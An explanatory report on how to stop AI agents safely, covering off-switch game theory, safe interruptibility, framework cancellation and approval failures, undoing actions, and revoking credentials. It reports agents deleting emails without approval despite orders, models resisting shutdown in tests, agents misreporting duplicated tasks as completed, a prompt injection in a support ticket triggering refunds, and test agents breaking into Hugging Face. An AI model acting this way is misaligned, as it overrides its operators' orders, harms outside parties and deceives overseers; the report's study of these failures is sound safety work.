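An agent that has read and understood an order may still not follow it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the order to wait in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

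An agent that values only finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no fear of shutdown, because stopping would keep it from finishing. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues concluded that an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what the person wants and treats the person's decision as information about that.

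In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is cancelling a booking. Cancelling the right one is worth +10 to the manager, and cancelling the wrong one −20. The agent wants whatever she wants, but is only 60% sure it has the right booking.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, nothing happens, and the value is 0.
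- If it defers to a manager who never makes mistakes, she approves the right cancellation and stops the wrong one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

Deferring is best because the manager stops the action only when it would do harm. This holds whatever the numbers are. If U is the action's value to the manager, deferring to a manager who never errs is worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be lower than the average of U (acting without asking) or zero (not acting). The agent therefore loses nothing by asking, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether U is positive.

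But suppose the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever booking is on the screen. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. If she is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 4.6, still much more than acting alone is worth. If she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the agent does better to switch itself off than to ask her.

The agent's confidence matters more. The table shows the expected values as the agent becomes surer that it has the right booking.

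| Agent's confidence | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

When the agent is 98% confident in an action, it expects to do better by acting than by asking a manager who errs 10% of the time. It would ask her only if it thought her error rate was below about 4%.

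The same reasoning applies when a stop message arrives while the agent is working. An agent that was 60% sure it had the right booking, and knows that the manager errs one time in ten, should lower that estimate to about 14%. Going ahead would then be worth about −16, so it stops. An agent that was 98% sure would still be about 84% sure after the message. It concludes that the manager has probably made a mistake and that going ahead is worth about +5.

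That may be a sensible conclusion if the agent really is right 98 times in 100. The danger is an agent that is sure but wrong, because it gives an order to stop the least weight when the order matters most. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a version of this objection. The agent's incentive to obey depends on it having a correct model of what people might want, and Carey constructs cases in which a mistake in that model removes the incentive.

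The game also assumes that the person has all the information they need to decide well. The manager may not have seen the cancellation terms that the agent has just read, so she might stop a cancellation that she would have approved if she had read them. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), show that when the agent knows things the person doesn't, the best strategy can include avoiding shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. Asking also has no downside in the original game. At 98% confidence, deferring to a person who never errs gains only 0.4, and the harm from a short delay could easily exceed that.

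A more basic difficulty is that the agent in the game shares the manager's interests. If it instead earned 10 points for any completed cancellation, right or wrong, it would get 10 by acting at once and an average of 6 by deferring to the manager, since she would refuse four times in ten. It would have no reason to ask her, however unsure it was about the booking. Today's web agents run on language models, which developers train by a mixture of methods, without programming in an explicit estimate of the user's interests as the game does. The game is therefore better evidence about what designers should aim for than about how OpenClaw or ChatGPT will respond to a message.

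### Whether agents learn to avoid interruptions

Training might also lead agents to resist interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so suppose it earns 10 points and sorting earns 6. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. If this interrupts half the fetching trips, and those trips earn nothing, fetching averages 5 points, less than sorting. The robot then learns to stay inside even on dry days, which nobody wanted.

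Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up learning the behaviour that would have been best without any interruptions. Whether it does so can depend on a detail of the learning method. Two common methods both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next: reward + γ × max Q(next state, any action).
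- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next: reward + γ × Q(next state, next action).

Here Q is the estimated value of an action in a given state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. When a person overrides the robot's next action, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning ignores the forced action and uses the best action the robot could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided that the interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change to its update rule makes it so.

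The result is about what an agent learns from interruptions. It does not show that an agent will follow an order to stop, because the theory assumes that the person can override the agent without its cooperation. The proofs also do not cover the large language models behind current web agents. The result does suggest a precaution for developers who train such agents by reinforcement, which is to leave interrupted runs out of the score. If every interrupted run counts as a failure, training may favour agents that finish before anyone can step in. Excluding those runs would remove that penalty, although it might not be enough to make the agent safely interruptible.

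Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command even if the agent's model of human wishes is wrong. Their obedience would depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works correctly. A stop control in the harness comes closer to this than a message to the agent does.

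## Halting a run and the actions already under way

A stop button works regardless of what the model outputs, but what it stops depends on how the developer connected it. When the office manager clicks Stop, the model may be writing its next reply, the harness may be carrying out an action from the previous one, and the travel site may be processing a request it has already received. Cutting off the model's reply stops new text from appearing on the screen, but the harness may still click and the site may still finish processing the request.

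When output stops appearing on screen, that is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. Pydantic, which publishes a toolkit for building agents, notes that its cancel command for streamed replies stops only the current model response. Whether the model provider also stops generating depends on the provider's software. OpenAI's sample code for following an agent session includes an instruction to retrieve the saved state if the stream of events closes before the agent's turn has ended.

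### Four conditions for a dependable stop

In a preprint from July 2026, an independent researcher set out what people can reasonably expect from an agent's approval, cancel and timeout controls:

1. While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat anything it has already done.
4. Once the harness has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

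The researcher tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used scripted actions instead of a model, so anyone can reproduce the results. None of the frameworks met all the conditions that applied to it.

| Framework | Action takes effect during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after a cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
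| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on another thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on another thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on another thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on another thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the late action has finished |

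**Parallel actions during a pause.** Frameworks save time by running several actions side by side in one step. An approval gate pauses only its own branch of the step, and the other branches keep going. Suppose the developer of the hotel agent wants a person to approve every change of booking, but has put the question in one branch and the cancellation in another:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
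| 0.0 s | The harness starts a step with two parallel branches |
| 0.1 s | One branch pauses to ask "Move the guest from 12 May to 14 May?" The other sends the cancellation |
| 0.6 s | The travel site accepts the cancellation |
| 0.7 s | The step ends, and the question appears on the manager's screen |
| 12.0 s | The manager clicks Reject |
| 12.1 s | The harness drops the new booking and reports that she rejected the change |

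The guest has no room even though the manager did everything right. Reacting faster would not have helped, because the frameworks finished the parallel action before they returned control to any program that could pass on her answer. In a demonstration, a real web request reached a test server 512 milliseconds before the rejection, but that gap was only the delay written into the script.

This failure breaks the second condition along with the first, since a rejection can't prevent something that has already happened.

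**Repeated actions after approval.** When a person approves an action in LangGraph, the framework restarts the paused part of the workflow from its beginning and repeats anything that part did before requesting approval. If it emailed the guest about the move and then asked the manager to approve it, the guest gets two emails. Three of the other frameworks store completed work and continue from there. Developers who use LangGraph can avoid the problem by not putting any action with an external effect before the approval request in the same part.

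**Work left on another thread.** A program can hand a slow job, such as waiting for a travel site to respond, to a separate thread. When the user cancels, the framework stops its main thread and reports that the run has ended, but the other thread keeps waiting and may click "Confirm" a few seconds later. The same action stopped cleanly in three Python frameworks when its code was of a kind that Python can interrupt. In LangGraph.js, even that kind of code kept running because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it. A user who clicks Cancel can't tell which kind of code the action uses.

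**Actions that finish after a deadline.** Suppose the harness allows 30 seconds for the new booking and the site takes 40. The harness reports a timeout, and ten seconds later the booking goes through. If the manager has meanwhile booked a room herself, the guest has two rooms. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this in one case by rejecting a time limit on code it can't interrupt.

### How often models trigger the leak

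The researcher then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and up to three actions with effects. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch.

An agent runs into this problem more often if its model tends to request an action that needs approval and at least one other action in the same reply. On ten tasks written to test this, GPT-4o produced such a reply in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely between tasks, reaching 75% for GPT-4o on a clean-up task and 34% for Claude on a transfer.

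The researcher ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble through LangGraph with four live models, using 300 runs per model. An action leaked in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. An action leaked every time a model produced the risky plan.

In customer-service episodes from τ-bench, a public agent test not written by the researcher, GPT-4o and Claude tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. Of 71 replies that requested an action needing approval, none also requested a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 such replies, while Claude never did.

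The hotel task may be riskier than those episodes. When the researcher gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequences, such as publishing a post and announcing it, the model requested both in one reply in all 500 runs. Cancelling a room and emailing the guest could easily look like such a pair. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

An attacker can also cause an agent to produce this plan. When the researcher planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other actions in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause.

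### A gate outside the framework

The researcher's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that the harness must consult before each external action. The harness submits the name of the run and a label for the action, and SoundGate works through its rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
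3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The harness carries out the action only after SoundGate releases it. In the hotel timeline, the fourth rule would have held the cancellation while the manager read the question. The first rule would apply to a thread that outlived a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In a small check on τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

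All of this holds only if every external action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it can bypass the gate, and nobody notices until it does. The researcher therefore also showed how to have the operating system block all of a tool's network traffic except to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unseen.

That safeguard would be awkward for a web agent because its browser has to reach the travel site just to read a page, so blocking the traffic would end the task. The gate would have to sit between the harness and the browser's clicks and identify the clicks that commit the manager to something. If a developer labels every click "click", rules two and four are of little use, because the gate can't distinguish a harmless click on "Next" from one on "Confirm cancellation".

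Developers might instead use Temporal, an established system for running long automated processes that survive crashes. It keeps a journal of completed actions, and in the researcher's tests it repeated nothing after a forced restart. But a parallel action still took effect while another branch waited for approval, and actions still took effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for actions that regularly reported back to Temporal while running, because Temporal sends the order to stop in its replies to those reports. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation and timeouts this way and doesn't promise a barrier, so developers have to handle late and parallel actions themselves.

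The measurements come from one researcher, who also designed the remedy, and they describe particular versions of the frameworks, which the makers may since have repaired. They don't cover hosted commercial products such as ChatGPT or Gemini, because outsiders can't instrument the software inside them. They also don't show how often these failures happen in real use. The researcher found 13 public reports of related failures, mostly about repeated actions and mishandled approvals, but none described an action going through while the user was deciding. Users might not notice when this happens, or might blame the tool. The scripted tests are still strong evidence that a button marked "Cancel" or "Reject" may not do what its label suggests.

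### Requests with an unknown outcome

Even a perfect gate can't stop an action it has already released. If the manager clicks Stop just after the agent has clicked "Confirm", the request is already on its way to the travel site. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that software on the agent's side can't promise to cancel a request that a remote service has accepted unless the service offers a way to do so. Withdrawing the agent's login may not help either if the service checks permission only when it accepts the request.

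If no new booking appears on the travel site, the first request may have been lost or may still be in a queue. Booking again works if the request was lost, but if it was queued, the guest ends up with two rooms when the first request goes through ten minutes later.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't solve this. Any rule that always gets the room booked must eventually send a second request if the site keeps showing no booking. If the first request arrives after that, there will be two bookings. Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If the site guaranteed to process each request within two minutes and update its list within one more, the manager could wait three minutes and check once to know whether the room was booked. Few services document such a limit.

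Li also tested how agents handle these failures, using simulated services that fail in known ways and 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. When a request had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56%. *RetryBench* (2026) reports from Li's study that, of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 65% of the late cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. The newer model does much better but, like the manager, can't see what is in the queue.

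An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request, and the service carries out requests with the same key at most once. An agent that gets no answer can therefore resend the request with the same key without repeating the action. When Li changed the simulated services so that all of them accepted keys, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left out the key at first or changed it on the second attempt.

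The key works only if the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on twelve workflows, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. The models succeeded in 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation of a completed action was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise manage. Keys prevented every duplicate at the three services that tracked them, while five services with no protection duplicated the action every time. An agent that books through a website's ordinary pages depends on whatever protection the site has built into its forms.

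The agent's report is little help here. Li found that in 90% of the episodes in which an agent had duplicated something, it reported the task as completed. After a halt, the manager should look for the booking and, if it isn't there, phone the hotel or the travel site before booking again.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Once an action has gone through, the main question is whether anyone can undo it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that work through screens, divides actions into three classes. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves nothing behind once someone undoes it. A compensable action has a lasting effect that a further action can offset. An irreversible action, such as deleting an account's archives, is permanent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) adds that the result of compensation has to be acceptable for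 what the user wants now, which may differ from what she wanted when the task began.

Very few external effects can be reversed exactly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The cancelled booking meets the first requirement, because the manager has the confirmation. It fails the second, because only the hotel can give the room back, and perhaps the third, because the hotel may have resold the room.

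| Effect in the hotel task | Class | What the manager can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates typed into an unsubmitted form | Reversible | Clear the form | Nothing |
| New booking with free cancellation | Compensable | Cancel it | A charge and a refund on the card statement |
| Cancellation of the old booking | Compensable while the hotel has a room | Book again | Possibly a higher price |
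| Email that the guest has read | Irreversible | Send a correction | The guest knows what the first email contained |

Sources disagree about how to classify the email. *Task-State Governance* counts a mistaken notification as compensable, because a second message can correct it. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to an outsider in their most severe class. Which view fits depends on the harm. A second message can repair nearly all the harm from giving the wrong dates, but it can't undo the disclosure of another guest's passport number.

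Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents use to act on files, databases and online services. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated only 31 as exactly restorable and put 115 in the most severe class. They drafted these ratings with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with about half and rated most of the others as harder to undo than the drafts had. The exact shares are uncertain, but the drafts probably understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

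Restoring the earlier state can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit and everything a colleague had written since the copy was made. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped.

A harness could use such ratings to decide when to ask for approval, but the tool labels in common use are a weak basis for this. Many tools carry these labels under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. The labels mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) finds that they do not fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight kinds of external failure it describes.

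Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when their gate, which sorts actions by reversibility, would have prompted the user for approval. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have done so 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that prompts before every change. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore did not reduce approval fatigue in this test. In runs with a planted attack, the gate caught all 29 harmful actions and the simple rule caught 18, but the gate did better only because it also treated visits to web pages as a way for data to leak out.

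### Undoing work after a stop

The saga, a database method from 1987, splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action that offsets it. If one of the smaller transactions fails, the system runs the compensating actions for those already completed.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. RAC, which logs each action, retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another way to get the car. If neither works, it uses the log to find the action that cancels each booking, and runs it with the confirmation number from the original response. It undoes each action only after undoing any others that depend on it. *SagaLLM* (2025) also uses a map of the dependencies between actions to choose the order.

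In tests on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast and as token-efficient as recovery planned by a language model, but these savings don't show that the result was right for the user. Another worry is that when RAC can't find an action that offsets a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects by default. This is exactly wrong for a tool that sends email, because the lack of an undo suggests that the effect is permanent. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs more work.

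Holding back an agent's external actions until the end would leave less to undo. *Cordon* (2026) describes a harness that collects these actions without releasing them, checks the whole set, and then either releases the approved ones or blocks them all. The manager could then stop the hotel task at any time during preparation without consequences. But an email that quotes the new confirmation number can't be ready until the booking exists. The travel site and the mail service also still don't commit together, so the release can fail halfway. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, sorting actions beforehand and requiring explicit permission for those that nothing can offset.

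Most research on long-running agents does not address this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Automatic compensation is also a poor fit for a stop button, because every compensating action is a new external action. If the manager clicks Stop and the harness then cancels the new booking, it has done something on the travel site that she didn't ask for, and may have incurred a fee. The cancellation request may also get lost, which leaves her with a second unknown outcome. Automatic compensation may be the best choice after a failure that nobody is there to see, but once a person has pressed Stop, the harness should stop, list what it has done and offer to undo it.

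### Stop at once or finish the step

If someone tries to stop the agent after it has cancelled the old booking and before it has made the new one, letting it finish would get the guest a room, but it would also let the agent spend more money after being told to stop.

As a rough example, suppose the new room costs 320 dollars with no refund, and there is a 5% chance the agent has picked the wrong one. Finishing the booking then has an expected loss of 16 dollars. If the agent stops instead and the room sells out before anyone books it, a comparable room costs 150 dollars more.

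- If the manager is at her desk, she can book within minutes. With a 2% chance that the room sells out first, stopping costs 3 dollars on average, so it is better to stop.
- If an automatic monitor stops the run at 3 am and nobody looks until 9, that chance may be 30%. Stopping then costs 45 dollars, so it is better to finish.
- If the monitor stopped the run because a web page may have hijacked the agent, the chance of a wrong booking may be 50%. Finishing then costs 160 dollars, and the run should stop even at 3 am.

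The harness rarely has information about why a person wants to stop, so an immediate halt is the safer default when someone is present to deal with the result. A second button could stop the run after the current step finishes.

Some frameworks can stop an agent immediately or let it reach a suitable stopping point first. The OpenAI Agents SDK stops a streamed run immediately by default, but a developer can have it complete the current turn first. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework that can wait for the agent to reach a safe point before cancelling it. A developer can add a time limit, such as five seconds, after which the framework immediately cancels the agent and any sub-agents.

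However, a safe stopping point for the software may be a terrible one for the guest. The moment after the travel site confirms the cancellation seems ideal for stopping the framework, because the action is complete and nothing is in progress, but it is the worst moment of the whole task for the guest. Sah and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, a fault before the service had changed anything did no lasting harm, but simple retries, idempotency keys and a local log all failed when a fault struck partway through a change with several parts.

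A developer therefore has to define safe points in terms of the task. Zhu and colleagues do this by listing every result the user approved and the order in which the results depend on each other. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the two bookings, removing an old configuration does not complete the task until its replacement is active. After an interruption, their planner decides whether to wait, check, try again, continue with other parts, undo a step or hand over to a person. It rules out any action that might cause a prohibited effect, however unlikely. In 58 paired tests with two models, agents with the planner's advice reached a verified finish 30 times, while agents with only the evidence did so 9 times. But the planner had a complete list of how each simulated service might behave, which no travel site supplies.

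A simpler remedy for the hotel task is to book the new room before cancelling the old one, so that a stop halfway leaves two bookings instead of none. This works as long as the old booking's refund deadline is far enough away. If the deadline is 6 pm and the agent starts at 5:55, a stop between the two steps could cost the manager 300 dollars, so the agent should ask her before it starts.

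## Cutting off an agent's access from outside

If the stop button fails, or the agent runs on a computer that the office manager can't reach, she can still revoke the agent's access. The process keeps running, but without the access it needs to act.

An agent that loses access to one account may try another it can still reach, so if the manager no longer trusts the agent, she should also halt it. Neither step will withdraw a request that the travel site has already accepted.

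### Seven places to cut

The agent's access depends on several things that different people control. Cutting any one of them stops only part of the hotel task.

| What to cut | Who can cut it | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser session | The manager or the travel site | Clicks inside the booking account | Email sent through a connected app |
| Access token | The manager or the mail service | Email sent through the connected app | The travel site, and any mailbox open in the browser |
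| The agent's own account, if it has one | The employer | New logins with that account | Sessions and tokens that services issued earlier |
| Network route | Whoever runs the agent's machine or network | New connections to the blocked sites | Connections to other sites |
| Link to the model | The model provider or whoever runs the harness | New decisions by the model | A program that the model has already written |
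| Account with the agent provider | The provider or the account's owner | New runs, and possibly the current one | Logins and tokens that the provider fails to clear |
| Admission to the website | The travel site | Requests that the site recognises as the agent's | Everything on other sites |

Signing out of the travel site normally ends the session on the site's own servers. Clearing the browser's cookies only deletes the browser's copy of the string that proves the login, so a copy elsewhere would still work. Many sites can sign an account out on all devices, which invalidates every copy but also signs out the manager.

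The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. It wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its connection to the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

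Cutting off an agent's access is easier if that access is narrow to begin with. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes four levels of network access in the NCSC's advice. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, at level 3 only the AI model, and at level 4 nothing outside its own sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). An agent that works on websites needs level 1 or 2. At level 2, the employer can remove the travel site from the list but keep the mail service, so the agent could still write to the guest.

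A block on the office network doesn't affect a cloud browser, because the browser's traffic leaves from the provider's machines. Some firewalls also check only new connections, so connections the agent opened before the block took effect may keep working.

Cutting the link to the model stops the agent from making new decisions but leaves its logins in place. If the model has already given the harness a small program to run, as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the program can finish without the model. Switching off a model for everyone would also affect people uninvolved in the incident. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that this could disrupt critical services that rely on the model.

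An employer can also reduce an agent's access without removing it, for example by letting it read bookings but not change them. Read-only access still carries risks. Heaton warns that an agent that can see private data, read outside content and make outbound connections can leak that data. A malicious page can contain instructions to put the data into the next web address the agent visits. Just fetching a page can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset on the site. On a badly designed travel site, opening a "confirm cancellation" link might cancel the room.

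The NCSC calls its August advice interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance. As of early October 2026, the interim version still appears to be current.

### Why a disabled account may keep working

Suppose the agent is emailing a list of guests through a connected mail account, one every 2 seconds. The manager spots a mistake in the text and disconnects the agent, but its access token has 10 minutes left. If the mail service checks only whether the token has expired, the agent can send 300 more emails in that time.

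A self-contained token carries its expiry time and the signature of the server that issued it. The mail service can verify both without contacting another server, so the check is fast and works even when the issuing server is down. But nothing in the token changes when the manager revokes it, so the mail service cannot detect the revocation this way.

The number of writes (actions that change something) still possible is the time for which the service keeps accepting the token, divided by the time between writes. For an agent that writes every 2 seconds:

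| How the service checks the token | Longest delay after revocation | Writes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, on a fresh one-hour token | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
| Expiry only, with 10 minutes left | 10 minutes | 300 |
| Expiry only, on a fresh one-minute token | 1 minute | 30 |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 |
| Asks the issuer at every request | None | 0 |

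If the manager revokes a one-hour token at a random moment, the token still has half an hour left on average, enough for 900 writes. Checking the token at every request removes this delay, except for requests the service has already accepted. But it adds a query to each request and creates a new point of failure. If the issuing server goes down, the mail service must either reject all requests or accept tokens it can't check.

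Connected apps usually get their tokens through a standard called OAuth. An app often receives a short-lived access token, which it presents with each request, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. Under RFC 7009, the OAuth revocation standard from 2013, the app sends a token back to the server that issued it, and the server invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server revokes only the refresh token, the agent can't renew its access but can keep using its current access token until that expires.

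The standard is also awkward to use on an agent that doesn't stop when told to. The revocation request has to come from the software that received the token, so a misbehaving harness would have to revoke its own access. The manager would instead use the mail service's page of connected apps, if it has one. The server also returns the same success code for a token it doesn't recognise as for one it has just revoked, so a developer who sends the wrong string will see no error.

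Disabling the agent's account in the company directory can have the same problem. It prevents new logins, but a travel site that checked the directory when the agent signed in may not check it again until the session ends.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision when a system checks permissions only at start-up. In one of its invented scenarios, a company's support agent relies on permissions it obtained at the start. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, uses those permissions to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

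The agencies recommend that a central policy service check an agent's identity and permissions at each request, and that credentials expire when the job is done. An employer can require this on its own systems, but on the travel site and the mail service it has to accept whatever checks those companies have built. After revoking access, the manager should therefore watch the account for further changes.

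Credentials that expire by themselves cut off an agent's access even if nobody notices the agent. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended them in IT Brew as a kind of ticking clock. But they can expire in the middle of a task, for example after the agent has cancelled a booking but before it has made the new one. The harness should therefore check that the agent has enough time left to finish before it cancels anything.

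### Stopping one agent and not its user

If several agents share one API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service), revoking it stops all of them. The NCSC therefore advises giving each agent its own identity. Heaton says an organisation that sees something odd can then tell which agent did it and switch off only that one. The NCSC includes every API key, OAuth grant and logged-in session when assessing the damage an agent could do, and a list of these can also show what to revoke.

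The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also want organisations to keep a registry of their agents, compare it regularly with those actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. When an agent delegates work, the delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what to whom. If the hotel agent has passed a token to a sub-agent that compares prices, revoking the hotel agent's token may not affect the sub-agent's, and without the record nobody may know that the sub-agent has one.

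Most of this helps only inside the organisation. On the travel site, the agent typically uses the manager's own login, so the two look like one customer. To stop the agent without also blocking the manager or anyone else, the site needs a way to identify the agent's requests, such as a token issued only to the agent, and has to check for it on every request.

| What the travel site blocks | Who else loses access |
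|---|---|
| The manager's account | The manager |
| The network address | Her colleagues, or with a cloud browser perhaps other customers of the provider |
| All requests signed by the agent's provider | Everyone else who uses that provider's agent |
| A token issued to this agent alone | Nobody |

A cryptographic signature identifies an agent more reliably than the name in its requests, because any program can copy a name but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers and only one signed its requests. A signature identifies the product, not the customer using it, so with the signature alone the travel site could block every copy of the agent but couldn't tell which one was cancelling the wrong room.

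Official advice has since moved towards identification. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations whose agents communicate with other people's systems to make that activity as easy as possible to trace back to them. A travel site could then at least phone the operator and ask them to stop the agent. Companies may hesitate to make their agents identifiable, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, whether or not it has the legal right to.

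Hostile agents won't identify themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises the NCSC's separate advice on these agents, which includes tests that keep out automated tools and limits on how many requests each account, token or session can make. Such limits also help contain a legitimate agent that has gone wrong. A limit of 10 emails a minute would have reduced the 300 unwanted emails to 100. A request limit would not have prevented the hotel cancellation, because cancelling a room takes only three clicks.

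### The Hugging Face intrusion

A service can sometimes end an agent's activity without knowing whose agent it is. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without knowing its source, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and that it then moved to contain them.

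Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not shut down the agents or tell their operator to. For a week after the attack ended, the only company able to halt them didn't know it needed to. Blocking agents at one site also leaves all the others exposed. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

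Other agents have reached outsiders during tests. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* cites a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. If the agents' traffic had carried the operator's name, the people affected would have known whom to contact. But that label is unreliable once an agent escapes the environment meant to contain it, because the software that adds the label may be part of that environment.

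The British government now plans to work on responding to incidents with AI agents as well as preventing them. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as promising to look at how to contain such incidents and support those affected.

### Kill switches for companies

Security companies have begun to promote "kill switches", a loose term for anything that shuts an agent down before it does more damage. The descriptions below come from the companies' statements to the press, which include no measurements of how quickly or completely their methods work.

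Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload an identity on the cloud platform where it runs. The platform's existing controls can then limit what each agent may reach, or revoke its access. Sherlock would route agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden spikes in activity, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals. On 28 September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level product meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity management, told TechRadar that he hopes the UK will consider kill switches in its planned cyber security law.

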